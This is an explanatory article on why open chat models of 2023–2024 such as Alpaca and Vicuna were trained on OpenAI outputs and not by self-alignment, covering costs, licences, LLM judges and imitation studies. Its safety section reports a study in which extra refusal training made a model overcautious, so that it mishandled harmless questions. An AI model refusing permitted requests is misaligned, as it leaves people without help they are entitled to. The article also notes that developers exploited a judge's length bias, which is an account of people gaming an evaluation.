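# Why open-model developers in 2023 and 2024 trained on GPT-4-class outputs instead of using self-alignment

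## Two ways to make an open chat assistant in 2023

An open-weight chat model is a language model that answers questions and carries out requests, and whose parameters outsiders can download, whatever the licence. In 2023 and 2024, most developers of such models taught them to behave as assistants by distillation, which means training on answers or ratings from a stronger model, usually one of OpenAI's. A few developers tried self-alignment instead, in which a model generates or judges its own training data using a short list of written principles, with few human examples and no stronger teacher. The choice affects who controls a model's values, because the training answers largely determine how the assistant handles contested or harmful requests.

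### What a base model does with a question

Both methods start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text and so may not answer a question. In January 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave reporters the example of asking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, GPT-3 might well produce more requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. (In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), it starts discussing gravity and relativity instead.) Such requests often appear on the web in lists of similar ones, so another request is a plausible continuation, even though it doesn't answer the first.

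A base model usually has the knowledge to answer a question, even if it doesn't stop at the answer. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu chat models, gives an example in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He gave a large base model from Meta the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a treaty on plant breeding. Tülu 3, a chat model, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the company's fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and reports that it took under 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

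### How OpenAI taught GPT-3 to answer

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. Later developers copied or tried to shortcut their recipe, which is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

They began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with the answers a model should give. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict those answers word by word. This is the same training method as before, applied to different text. A model that has seen enough questions followed by answers will follow the next question with an answer.

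Next came preference data, meaning records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course, has a simple specimen. Asked why the sky is blue, one response names the scattering of short wavelengths by air molecules, and the other puts it down to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the former. People can make that judgement much faster than they can write a good answer, which is the practical reason for collecting it. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model on the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score r, fitted so that

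P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a wide gap means near certainty.

In the last step, the model answered another 31,000 prompts for which people had not written or ranked answers. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its supervised version. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising too hard for its score produces answers that read badly despite high scores, typically longer ones. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference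 optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly.

Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This showed developers outside OpenAI that a small model trained on the right examples could beat a much larger one trained without them, but OpenAI did not release its examples.

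### LLaMA: a model without the answers

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. They estimated that developing the family used 2,048 high-end processors for about five months. Few university groups could have paid for that, but they could now build on Meta's models. Meta offered the models under a noncommercial research licence and granted access case by case (Meta AI, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023), but the weights leaked online within a fortnight.

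Meta did very little to make LLaMA converse. Touvron and colleagues ran one brief instruction-tuning experiment, which raised the 65-billion-parameter model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 63.4% to 68.9%, but they said it was not their paper's focus. Most public instruction data consisted of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had already trained GPT-3 on two such collections and found them slightly worse than their own supervised data. The academic tasks differed from what OpenAI's customers asked for. About 46% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing and another 11% for brainstorming, while 3.5% asked for classification, a staple of academic datasets.

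By March 2023 an outside team could get a base model roughly in GPT-3's class, but the team still needed a few tens of thousands of good answers to the things people actually ask. It could have either people or a model write these answers. The OpenAssistant project had people write them, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents the resulting dataset as an effort to "democratize" alignment research.

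### Self-Instruct, and who writes the answers

The standard way to have a model write training examples was a few months old. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) built a training set from text that GPT-3 generated.

1. The researchers wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example.
2. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two machine-written, and let it continue the list. (The habit that ruins the Moon landing request is exactly what this step needs.)
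3. For each new instruction GPT-3 wrote an input, where the task called for one, and then an answer. For classification tasks it wrote the label first and an input to match, because otherwise the inputs bunched under one label.
4. A filter admitted a new instruction to the pool only if its wording overlapped with every existing one by less than a set threshold, 0.7 on a standard similarity score. Other rules threw out repeated or malformed examples and tasks about images.
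5. The loop ran until the pool held about 52,000 instructions, and the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the lot.

Training GPT-3 on data it had generated from only 175 handwritten tasks raised its score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT scored 40.8. On 252 everyday requests that the researchers wrote and graded themselves, the self-trained model came within 5% of the same InstructGPT.

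GPT-3 was far better at thinking up tasks than at doing them. One author checked 200 examples and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the answers to be correct and acceptable. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the tasks, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the best InstructGPT model of the time) rewrite every answer, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. This model did 10% better than the version trained on GPT-3's own answers. They called this distillation and suggested that there was much more to gain from it.

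Alpaca, the Stanford model that started the wave of LLaMA chatbots in March 2023, was trained on answers from text-davinci-003. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) introduced Dromedary, which used the same 175 seed prompts as Alpaca but was trained on answers that LLaMA itself generated, guided by sixteen written principles.

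One experiment on 252 prompts, with GPT-3 as the only student, doesn't settle which route is better. Another reason to doubt that self-generated answers would suit LLaMA's users was Wang and colleagues' warning that their method might work best for larger models and so exclude people without much computing power. Their method had succeeded with a model of 175 billion parameters, while the LLaMA models that a small group could comfortably fine-tune had 7 or 13 billion. Models that small can still learn to copy a stronger model's answers, even when they couldn't have written those answers themselves.

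### What the two names cover

"Distillation" originally meant training a small model to match a large model's probabilities for every possible next word. Developers who trained on ChatGPT's answers had only the text. Lambert shows in *Lecture 7* that distillation from text alone is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher model's outputs. Any team that could fine-tune a model could therefore distil, with no new code and no reward model.

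"Self-alignment" is also used more loosely. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023), a paper from Meta, applies the word to a method in which a model writes an instruction that each human-written web page could answer, then selects the best pairs for training. This avoids a teacher model, but nobody writes down principles or values in advance, so it falls outside the narrower sense that matters for control.

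The best-known method built on principles was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking harmful answers, so they used roughly ten written principles, the "constitution", instead. In their main example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the starting model recommends an app. The researchers prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it generates a critique citing invasion of privacy. They then prompt it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea and mentions legal trouble. They repeated this process with principles drawn at random and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions. In a further stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. This preference data,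 called AI feedback, replaced human harm labels in an otherwise normal RLHF run. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm.

Anthropic started from a model that had already been through RLHF for helpfulness, not from a base model, and used human helpfulness labels in the later stage too. Sun and colleagues presented this as the main difference from Dromedary, which started from the base LLaMA model alone. A team that wanted to follow Anthropic in March 2023 would first have needed a competent open assistant to do the critiquing, which was what it was trying to build.

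### The open assistants of spring 2023

Sun and colleagues also drew up a comparison of recent assistants, which serves as a small census. These are its open models:

| Assistant | Annotations | Source | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | text-davinci-003 | Self-Instruct, distillation |
| Vicuna | 70,000 | Users and ChatGPT | Distillation |
| Koala | 472,000 | People and teacher models | Distillation, supervised fine-tuning |
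| OpenAssistant | 161,000 | Human annotators | Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF |
| Dolly-V2 | 15,000 | Human annotators | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Dromedary | Under 300 lines | Humans | Self-Instruct, self-alignment |

Three of the six open models learned from a teacher's outputs, two from human annotators, and Dromedary from neither. The six are only a selection (Sun and colleagues mention another model, Baize, that also trained on ChatGPT's outputs), so the proportions mean little. InstructGPT is listed among the closed models with 77,000 annotations, the total of its three sets of prompts, though the last 31,000 had no human labels. Sun and colleagues, who made Dromedary, compared the models by number of annotations, where Dromedary was bound to do best, and left out computing cost and answer quality. Still, they listed Constitutional AI among the techniques behind Claude and GPT-4, both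 closed. Companies with strong models were already using written principles, but among the six open projects only Dromedary used them.

### Cost, quality, licence and values

Hardly any developers wrote that they had considered self-alignment and rejected it, so we mostly have to infer their motives from what they built, what they paid and what they were allowed to do.

The price of human labels is a good reason to avoid human annotators, but not a reason to prefer a teacher model to self-alignment. Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for a model's judgement. Self-alignment requires no purchased labels, though it does need the hardware to generate data with a large base model.

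Early evidence on quality leaned towards using a separate teacher model. Besides the 10% gain in the Self-Instruct experiment, Li and colleagues reported that their model beat all other LLaMA-based models "not relying on distillation data" on a public leaderboard, a qualification they would hardly have needed if it had also beaten the distilled models. Looking back, Lambert holds that GPT-4 was the first model reliable enough to generate or supervise training data. If he is right, that counts against using LLaMA as its own teacher, but also against the GPT-3.5-class models that taught Alpaca and Vicuna.

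Licensing, however, favoured self-alignment. Meta's noncommercial terms applied to anyone who built on LLaMA by either method, but developers who distilled OpenAI's models were also subject to its ban on using outputs to develop competing models.

The two methods also differ in how openly they set a model's values. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense. A developer who trains on such a model's answers inherits the results of those people's choices without seeing the guidance OpenAI gave them. In self-alignment, the developer writes down principles that anyone can read and edit. Writing them down doesn't make them representative, though. Bai and colleagues called their selection of principles "fairly ad hoc", and Sun and colleagues brainstormed theirs.

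## Alpaca: 52,000 answers bought for under $500

On 13 March 2023, 17 days after Meta released LLaMA, five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in *Alpaca* that academics needed to study why assistants such as ChatGPT produce falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic text, but had "no easily accessible model that comes close in capabilities" to closed models. Building one on an academic budget required a strong base model and good instruction data. The team used LLaMA as the base and bought the data from OpenAI.

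Those reasons explain why the team wanted cheap data, but not why it wanted a teacher model. Taori and colleagues wrote only that the Self-Instruct paper suggested using "an existing strong language model", although in that paper's main experiment GPT-3 generated its own training data. The team also wanted a stand-in for the closed models and their faults, so a close imitation may have suited it better than an independent assistant, though it didn't give this as a reason.

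### How text-davinci-003 wrote the data

For each call to OpenAI's API, a script drew three of Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks at random and put them at the top of a list of twenty, which text-davinci-003 then completed. Willison (2023) printed the whole prompt in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* on the day of the release. Its nine requirements are nearly all about variety and format: vary the verbs, write in English, don't ask for pictures or a wake-up call at 5pm, keep answers under 100 words. In one pass, text-davinci-003 generated the instruction, any accompanying text (such as an article to summarise) and the answer.

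The team listed its changes to the Self-Instruct pipeline in the project's README, which the code index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. It asked for twenty tasks per call, which cut the cost significantly. It also stopped treating classification tasks differently, and generated one example per instruction where Wang and colleagues had generated two or three. The team produced 52,002 examples for less than $500. It acknowledged in its datasheet, tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, that some of the instructions may have no good answer.

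Alpaca's training consisted entirely of supervised fine-tuning on these examples. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre processors, which cost under $100 to rent.

### A cent an example

Each instruction with its answer cost just under a cent ($500 / 52,002 = $0.0096). Three months earlier, *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) had estimated one to two cents per example for similar machine-written data and $0.50 to $1.00 per example from a human annotator. At those human prices, Alpaca's dataset would have cost $26,000 to $52,000.

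Even that is probably too low. The human prices come originally from *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on crowdsourced language tests, and cover datasets in which annotators typically wrote a single sentence that followed from another or contradicted it. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour for related work at Stanford. At that rate 50 cents buys less than a minute and a half, which is little time to think up a task and write a good answer. If each example took five minutes, the total would be about $91,000. Large companies paid far more for human data. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* gives an estimate of $6–10 million for the million-odd human comparisons behind Llama 2, Meta's next model.

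The team bought more data than it needed, though nobody on it could have known this in March. Dubois and colleagues, several of whom had built Alpaca, later trained the same LLaMA model on just 10,000 of the examples, and crowdworkers liked the result at least as well. Ten thousand human-written examples would have cost $5,000 at the low price and $17,500 at five minutes each. That is much more than the $96 for 10,000 generated examples, but a group that went on to spend $3,000 on 10,000 human comparisons could have afforded it.

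Self-generated data was cheap too. Wang and colleagues had spent around $600 on generating their entire dataset with untuned GPT-3.

### Why not LLaMA's own answers?

Quality explains the choice of teacher model better than price does. Honovich and colleagues had trained an 11-billion-parameter model several times on 2,000 examples, changing only which model wrote the examples, and scored each version on a benchmark of language tasks.

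| Model that wrote the tasks | Model that wrote the answers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 (base) | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 (base) | GPT-3 (base) | 4.1 |

A base model could generate tasks almost as well as a tuned one, but its answers were nearly worthless as training data, mainly because GPT-3 often began with the correct answer and then ran on into repetitions or tangents. Honovich and colleagues thought clean-up rules might fix this but left that for later work. Wang and colleagues had set the API to stop GPT-3's output at specified strings, which may be part of why they got useful data from the same base model. Usable self-generated answers were therefore possible, but they took more engineering than answers from text-davinci-003, which were usable straight away.

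It is unclear whether any of this influenced the Stanford team. Taori and colleagues did not report trying another source. They closed their announcement with open questions, including "What are alternatives to using self-instruct on text-davinci-003?", which suggests that they hadn't yet compared any. They may also have been in a hurry. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at the university, said that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out, and that somebody was going to be the first to fine-tune it.

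### Ninety wins against eighty-nine

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, its teacher model, on Self-Instruct's set of everyday requests, without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

This result was widely repeated, but it is weak evidence. With 179 judgements, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The judges had also built one of the two models. Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* notes that they had trained only one Alpaca at each size, so they had little idea how much the result would vary between training runs.

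Dubois and colleagues ran a better test two months later, with paid crowdworkers and 805 instructions. Alpaca was not far behind its teacher, text-davinci-003, winning 40.7% of their comparisons. The untuned LLaMA won 6.5%. The crowdworkers preferred long answers, which probably hurt Alpaca because its answers were short. Taori and colleagues attributed the short answers to the style of text-davinci-003, but their own prompt had capped answers at 100 words.

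Alpaca also made things up more often than its teacher, text-davinci-003. Taori and colleagues showed it naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city had stopped being in 1974. *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), an independent reproduction of the model, includes sample answers to a question about the king of France in 2019. Alpaca named Emmanuel Macron. Text-davinci-003 also gave a confused answer, calling the kingship "largely symbolic", but it added that France is a republic and Macron its president.

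### Three grounds for banning commercial use

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was noncommercial, OpenAI's terms barred using its outputs to build competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures.

LLaMA's licence already restricted Alpaca, so avoiding OpenAI's ban would have made no practical difference to the model itself. The ban mattered more for the dataset, which other people could use to train base models with freer licences. The team's own files conflict on how the data is licensed. The README puts it under a noncommercial Creative Commons licence, the datasheet under an open-data licence that allows commercial use, and the model card under Apache 2.0, which also allows commercial use. However, the datasheet and the model card both rule out uses that compete with OpenAI.

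The team released its data, data-generation code and training recipe immediately. It reasoned that once such a simple recipe was public, releasing the rest added little risk. It held back Alpaca's weights while it waited for guidance from Meta. Eventually it published the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which let anyone who already had LLaMA reconstruct the model.

### How fast others copied it

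After the release, developers could train their own Alpaca without using OpenAI's services. The 52,000 examples came as a single 21.7-megabyte download, and the fine-tuning ran on standard code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools. Developers didn't have to train a reward model or keep reinforcement learning stable.

The hardware requirement fell almost immediately. Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, wrote the first lines of *Alpaca-LoRA* on the day of the release. His version used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. It ran within five hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, and by Wang's account its answers were comparable to Alpaca's, possibly with more minor mistakes. By 2 April, The Stanford Daily reported, more than 2,400 GitHub users had made their own copies of the Stanford repository.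 Ecosyste.ms counted 4,053 copies in 2025, so more than half of them date from the first three weeks. (Making a copy takes one click, so this measures interest better than it measures trained models.)

Companies were also quick to use Alpaca's data. On 24 March the software company Databricks announced Dolly, which it had made by training GPT-J, a two-year-old open model with 6 billion parameters, on that data. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reported that the training took 30 minutes on one machine. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Databricks called it "something anybody can do for a hundred dollars". Conover and colleagues argued that companies should own their models, partly because different companies want different behaviour. But Dolly had learned its behaviour from text-davinci-003's answers, none of which Databricks had chosen.

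Databricks built Dolly on GPT-J, which avoided LLaMA's licence but not the restrictions on the training data. Willison called it a shame that Databricks had reused "license-encumbered" examples, and expected someone to make an unrestricted replacement soon. Databricks made one itself, using 15,000 human-written examples to train Dolly 2.0, which it released on 12 April under a licence that allowed commercial use. It seems that such a licence could be worth the cost of human-written answers to a company with customers.

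### Filters on the demo, nothing in the training

The Stanford team built its safety measures into a public web demo. A filter blocked harmful content using OpenAI's moderation service, and therefore OpenAI's definition of harm. A watermark, a statistical pattern in the wording, let others detect some of Alpaca's output. Neither measure changed the model, and Taori and colleagues recognised that people who trained their own copies would get around both. They closed the demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters.

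In the README, the Alpaca team warned that it had "not yet fine-tuned the Alpaca model to be safe and harmless". The closest thing to a principle in the data-generation prompt was a requirement that each answer be "appropriate", which the prompt did not define. The script's word filter only screened for tasks a text model can't handle, using words like "image", "video" and "music".

OpenAI's safety training mostly didn't carry over with the answers. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca's data, then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law. Of the first 50 responses, 44 were unsafe. The model usually replied safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would still argue for such a claim when told to.

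This is probably because hardly anyone had asked the teacher model, text-davinci-003, for anything harmful. It had continued lists of haikus, idioms and film recommendations, and a student model can't learn refusals that aren't in its training data. Bianchi and colleagues noted that models trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT did learn some of its guardrails.

They also found that adding 500 to 1,000 examples of safe responses to the 20,000 made the model substantially less harmful, with no measurable loss of ability. With 2,000, it became overcautious and mishandled more than half of a set of harmless questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?". The safe responses, mostly refusals, came from GPT-3.5-turbo, another OpenAI model, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. At Alpaca's price per example, a thousand of them would have cost about ten dollars, so values can't have been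 left out of the recipe to save money.

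## Vicuna, and the Berkeley test of what imitation transfers

On 30 March 2023, 17 days after Alpaca, researchers from Berkeley and four other universities released Vicuna, a LLaMA chatbot trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The group, LMSYS, reported that Vicuna had over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In May, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), from a second Berkeley group, found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its style and refusals but hardly any of its knowledge.

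### Free answers from ShareGPT

ShareGPT was a website where people could post their conversations with ChatGPT. For *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS collected about 70,000 of these conversations through the site's public API, filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality ones, and split those that were too long for the model. It then adapted Alpaca's training scripts and fine-tuned LLaMA to predict ChatGPT's side of each conversation.

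LMSYS paid nothing for its data because ShareGPT's users had already done the prompting, whereas the Alpaca team had paid OpenAI just under $500. Training took a day on eight A100 processors and cost around $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version and $140 for the 7-billion one. LMSYS used spare cloud machines, which are cheaper to rent because the provider can take them back at any moment. It estimated that training would otherwise have cost about $1,000 and $500, respectively.

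The free data also suited a chatbot better than Alpaca's did. Real people had asked the questions, and many had followed up on the answers. Gudibande and colleagues sorted 50 random ShareGPT queries by hand and found that 31% were requests for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions and 16% were requests for code. The answers were also much longer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's replies averaged 373 tokens (words or parts of words) in a bigger version of the dataset that LMSYS used later, against 65 for the answers in Alpaca's data.

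LMSYS said it built Vicuna because the details of ChatGPT's training were unclear, which held back open research. It did not explain why it used ChatGPT's answers instead of having LLaMA write its own, and Dromedary, which took the latter approach, didn't come out until May. LMSYS probably chose ChatGPT's answers for convenience, since they were good, already existed, and were free, and the Stanford team had published code for training on them.

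LMSYS had even less control over its model's behaviour than the Alpaca team, which had at least written the prompt that produced its data. LMSYS did not choose the questions or the answers and could only filter them. It acknowledged that it had not optimised Vicuna enough to guarantee safety. Like the Alpaca team, it used OpenAI's moderation service to screen inputs to its public demo.

### Where the 90% came from

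LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, such as roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (estimating hard-to-measure quantities). For each question, LMSYS showed GPT-4 an answer from Vicuna and one from another chatbot, and had it score each out of 10. LMSYS then added up each chatbot's scores.

| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (untuned) | 513 | 694 |
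| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The 90% claim comes from the last row, where 638 is 92% of 693. It is less impressive than it sounds, because untuned LLaMA, which often fails to answer the question at all, got 74% of Vicuna's total. The useful part of the scale is therefore narrow. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on the opponent. Vicuna looks weaker when questions are counted instead of points. GPT-4 rated its answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions.

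LMSYS marked the figure with an asterisk, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. The figure spread more widely than these caveats. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that claims like LMSYS's had led many people in the technology industry to believe that closed models would soon have no advantage.

### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

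Using GPT-4 as a judge soon became routine. Members of LMSYS turned their improvised test into MT-Bench, which has 80 questions written by people, each with a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the model's score is the average.

AlpacaEval, from Stanford, uses 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the Alpaca demo. A GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers checked it against 20,000 human annotations. Both tests let a small team check quickly, without hiring anyone, whether a change in training had helped.

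To test whether GPT-4's judgments could replace people's, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement was near 100% when one model was far better than the other and about 70% when the two were close, so GPT-4 was least reliable on the comparisons where developers most needed help.

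They also checked the judge for biases. To test for position bias, they generated pairs of similar answers, asked for a verdict, then swapped the order and asked again. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. A good judge should not have preferred the padded version.

| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | Preferred the padded answer |
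|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |

When swapping the order of two answers changed its verdict, GPT-4 usually favoured whichever came first. The remedy was to ask for a verdict in both orders and count a win only if the two agreed. GPT-4's weakness at grading mathematics was harder to fix. In 14 of 20 trials it marked a wrong answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to three.

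Open models were much worse judges. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge, it gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places in only 11% to 16% of cases, depending on the prompt, and it often ignored the required output format. Further training on 20,000 human votes gave promising results, but a developer who wanted an open model to judge its own answers in mid-2023 would have had to do that training first. Self-alignment methods that rely on a model's own judgements were therefore harder for small teams than the price of computing suggests.

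GPT-4 resisted padded lists, but length still influenced its judgments. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to be as concise as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. Asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%, so a one-line change to the prompt could move a model far up the leaderboard.

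Their correction was to fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and then remove the effect of length. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, they estimated

P(m beats b on x) = σ(quality gap + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + difficulty of x).

Here σ is the logistic function again, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so an answer ten times too long gains little over one five times too long. Setting the length term to zero gives the win rate the model would have had if both answers had been equally long. GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates under the different prompts narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where internet users vote blind between two models,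 also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Did the tests favour OpenAI's students?

If GPT-4 scored answers higher for resembling its own, the tests would have overstated the benefit of training on OpenAI's outputs in comparisons such as Vicuna's lead over Dromedary.

Some of the evidence points that way. Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 3,000 conversations, selected from those with GPT-4, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on the full dataset, with 77 times as many tokens, produced a score of 6.00. Alpaca-7B, whose training data was about as large as the 3,000 conversations, scored 4.54. Yet Alpaca did better than the 3,000-conversation Vicuna on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 40.1% to 37.3%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a little good data could quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)".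 (Alpaca had also seen no follow-up questions in training, which make up half of MT-Bench, so style may not account for the whole gap.)

*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested for favouritism more directly. The researchers trained student models on the outputs of different teachers, then had the teachers judge them. In most pairings the judge strongly favoured its own student, though not when students of GPT-4o were compared with students of Llama 3.3. The bias was strongest for small students. The researchers suggested that small models may mainly learn surface features such as format, which a related judge then rewards. Most open chat models of 2023 were small models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models and graded by GPT-4.

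There is also good evidence on the other side. Human voters in Zheng and colleagues' study ranked the models much as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, but it also raised some other models' rates, and Zheng and colleagues could not establish that it preferred its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same answers as GPT-4 Turbo, and all three ranked the five tested models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own.

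The bias towards length hurt OpenAI's own models, which tended to give shorter answers. After the correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places on AlpacaEval. Open models trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods lost the most, and Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with open developers having exploited the judge's bias.

The tests probably favored models trained on OpenAI outputs, but mostly by rewarding a style that people also liked. Replacing GPT-4 with human raters would not have removed that advantage. A self-aligned model that gave correct but plainer answers would have scored lower with either kind of judge. Nobody had GPT-4 compare distilled and self-aligned models of equal accuracy, so we don't know how much lower. Developers who chose their methods by these scores still had a reason to distil.

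### The Berkeley experiment

Gudibande and colleagues were well placed to question imitation because seven of the eight had built Koala, another LLaMA chatbot trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. They started with three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They then made two kinds of training data.

The broad dataset was meant for imitating ChatGPT's behaviour in general. It combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. Like LMSYS, the team collected this data without paying for OpenAI's API. The team trained models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more imitation data helped.

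The narrow dataset targeted one skill, answering short factual questions like those in Natural Questions, a benchmark built around facts in Wikipedia. The researchers started with ten question-answer pairs, on topics such as who plays a television character or when a team last won, and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more in the same form.

About 70 crowdworkers then compared the broad models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This measure is generous because it counts ties in the model's favor, so even two identical models would score above 50% if raters called any. Even so, Gudibande and colleagues said the quality initially surprised them. GPT-4 gave similar results when used as a judge. But the ratings hardly improved with more imitation data, while they did improve with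 a larger base model.

The factual test looked very different.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

These are scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31. Broad imitation lowered both models' scores. Narrow imitation, with only 6,000 examples, closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT.

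Format may explain some of this, because the scores do not separate knowing an answer from giving it in the right form. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected wording, and a model trained to chat may give the right name in the middle of a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drops to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The narrow data may likewise have helped partly because its answers were a few words long, as the benchmark requires.

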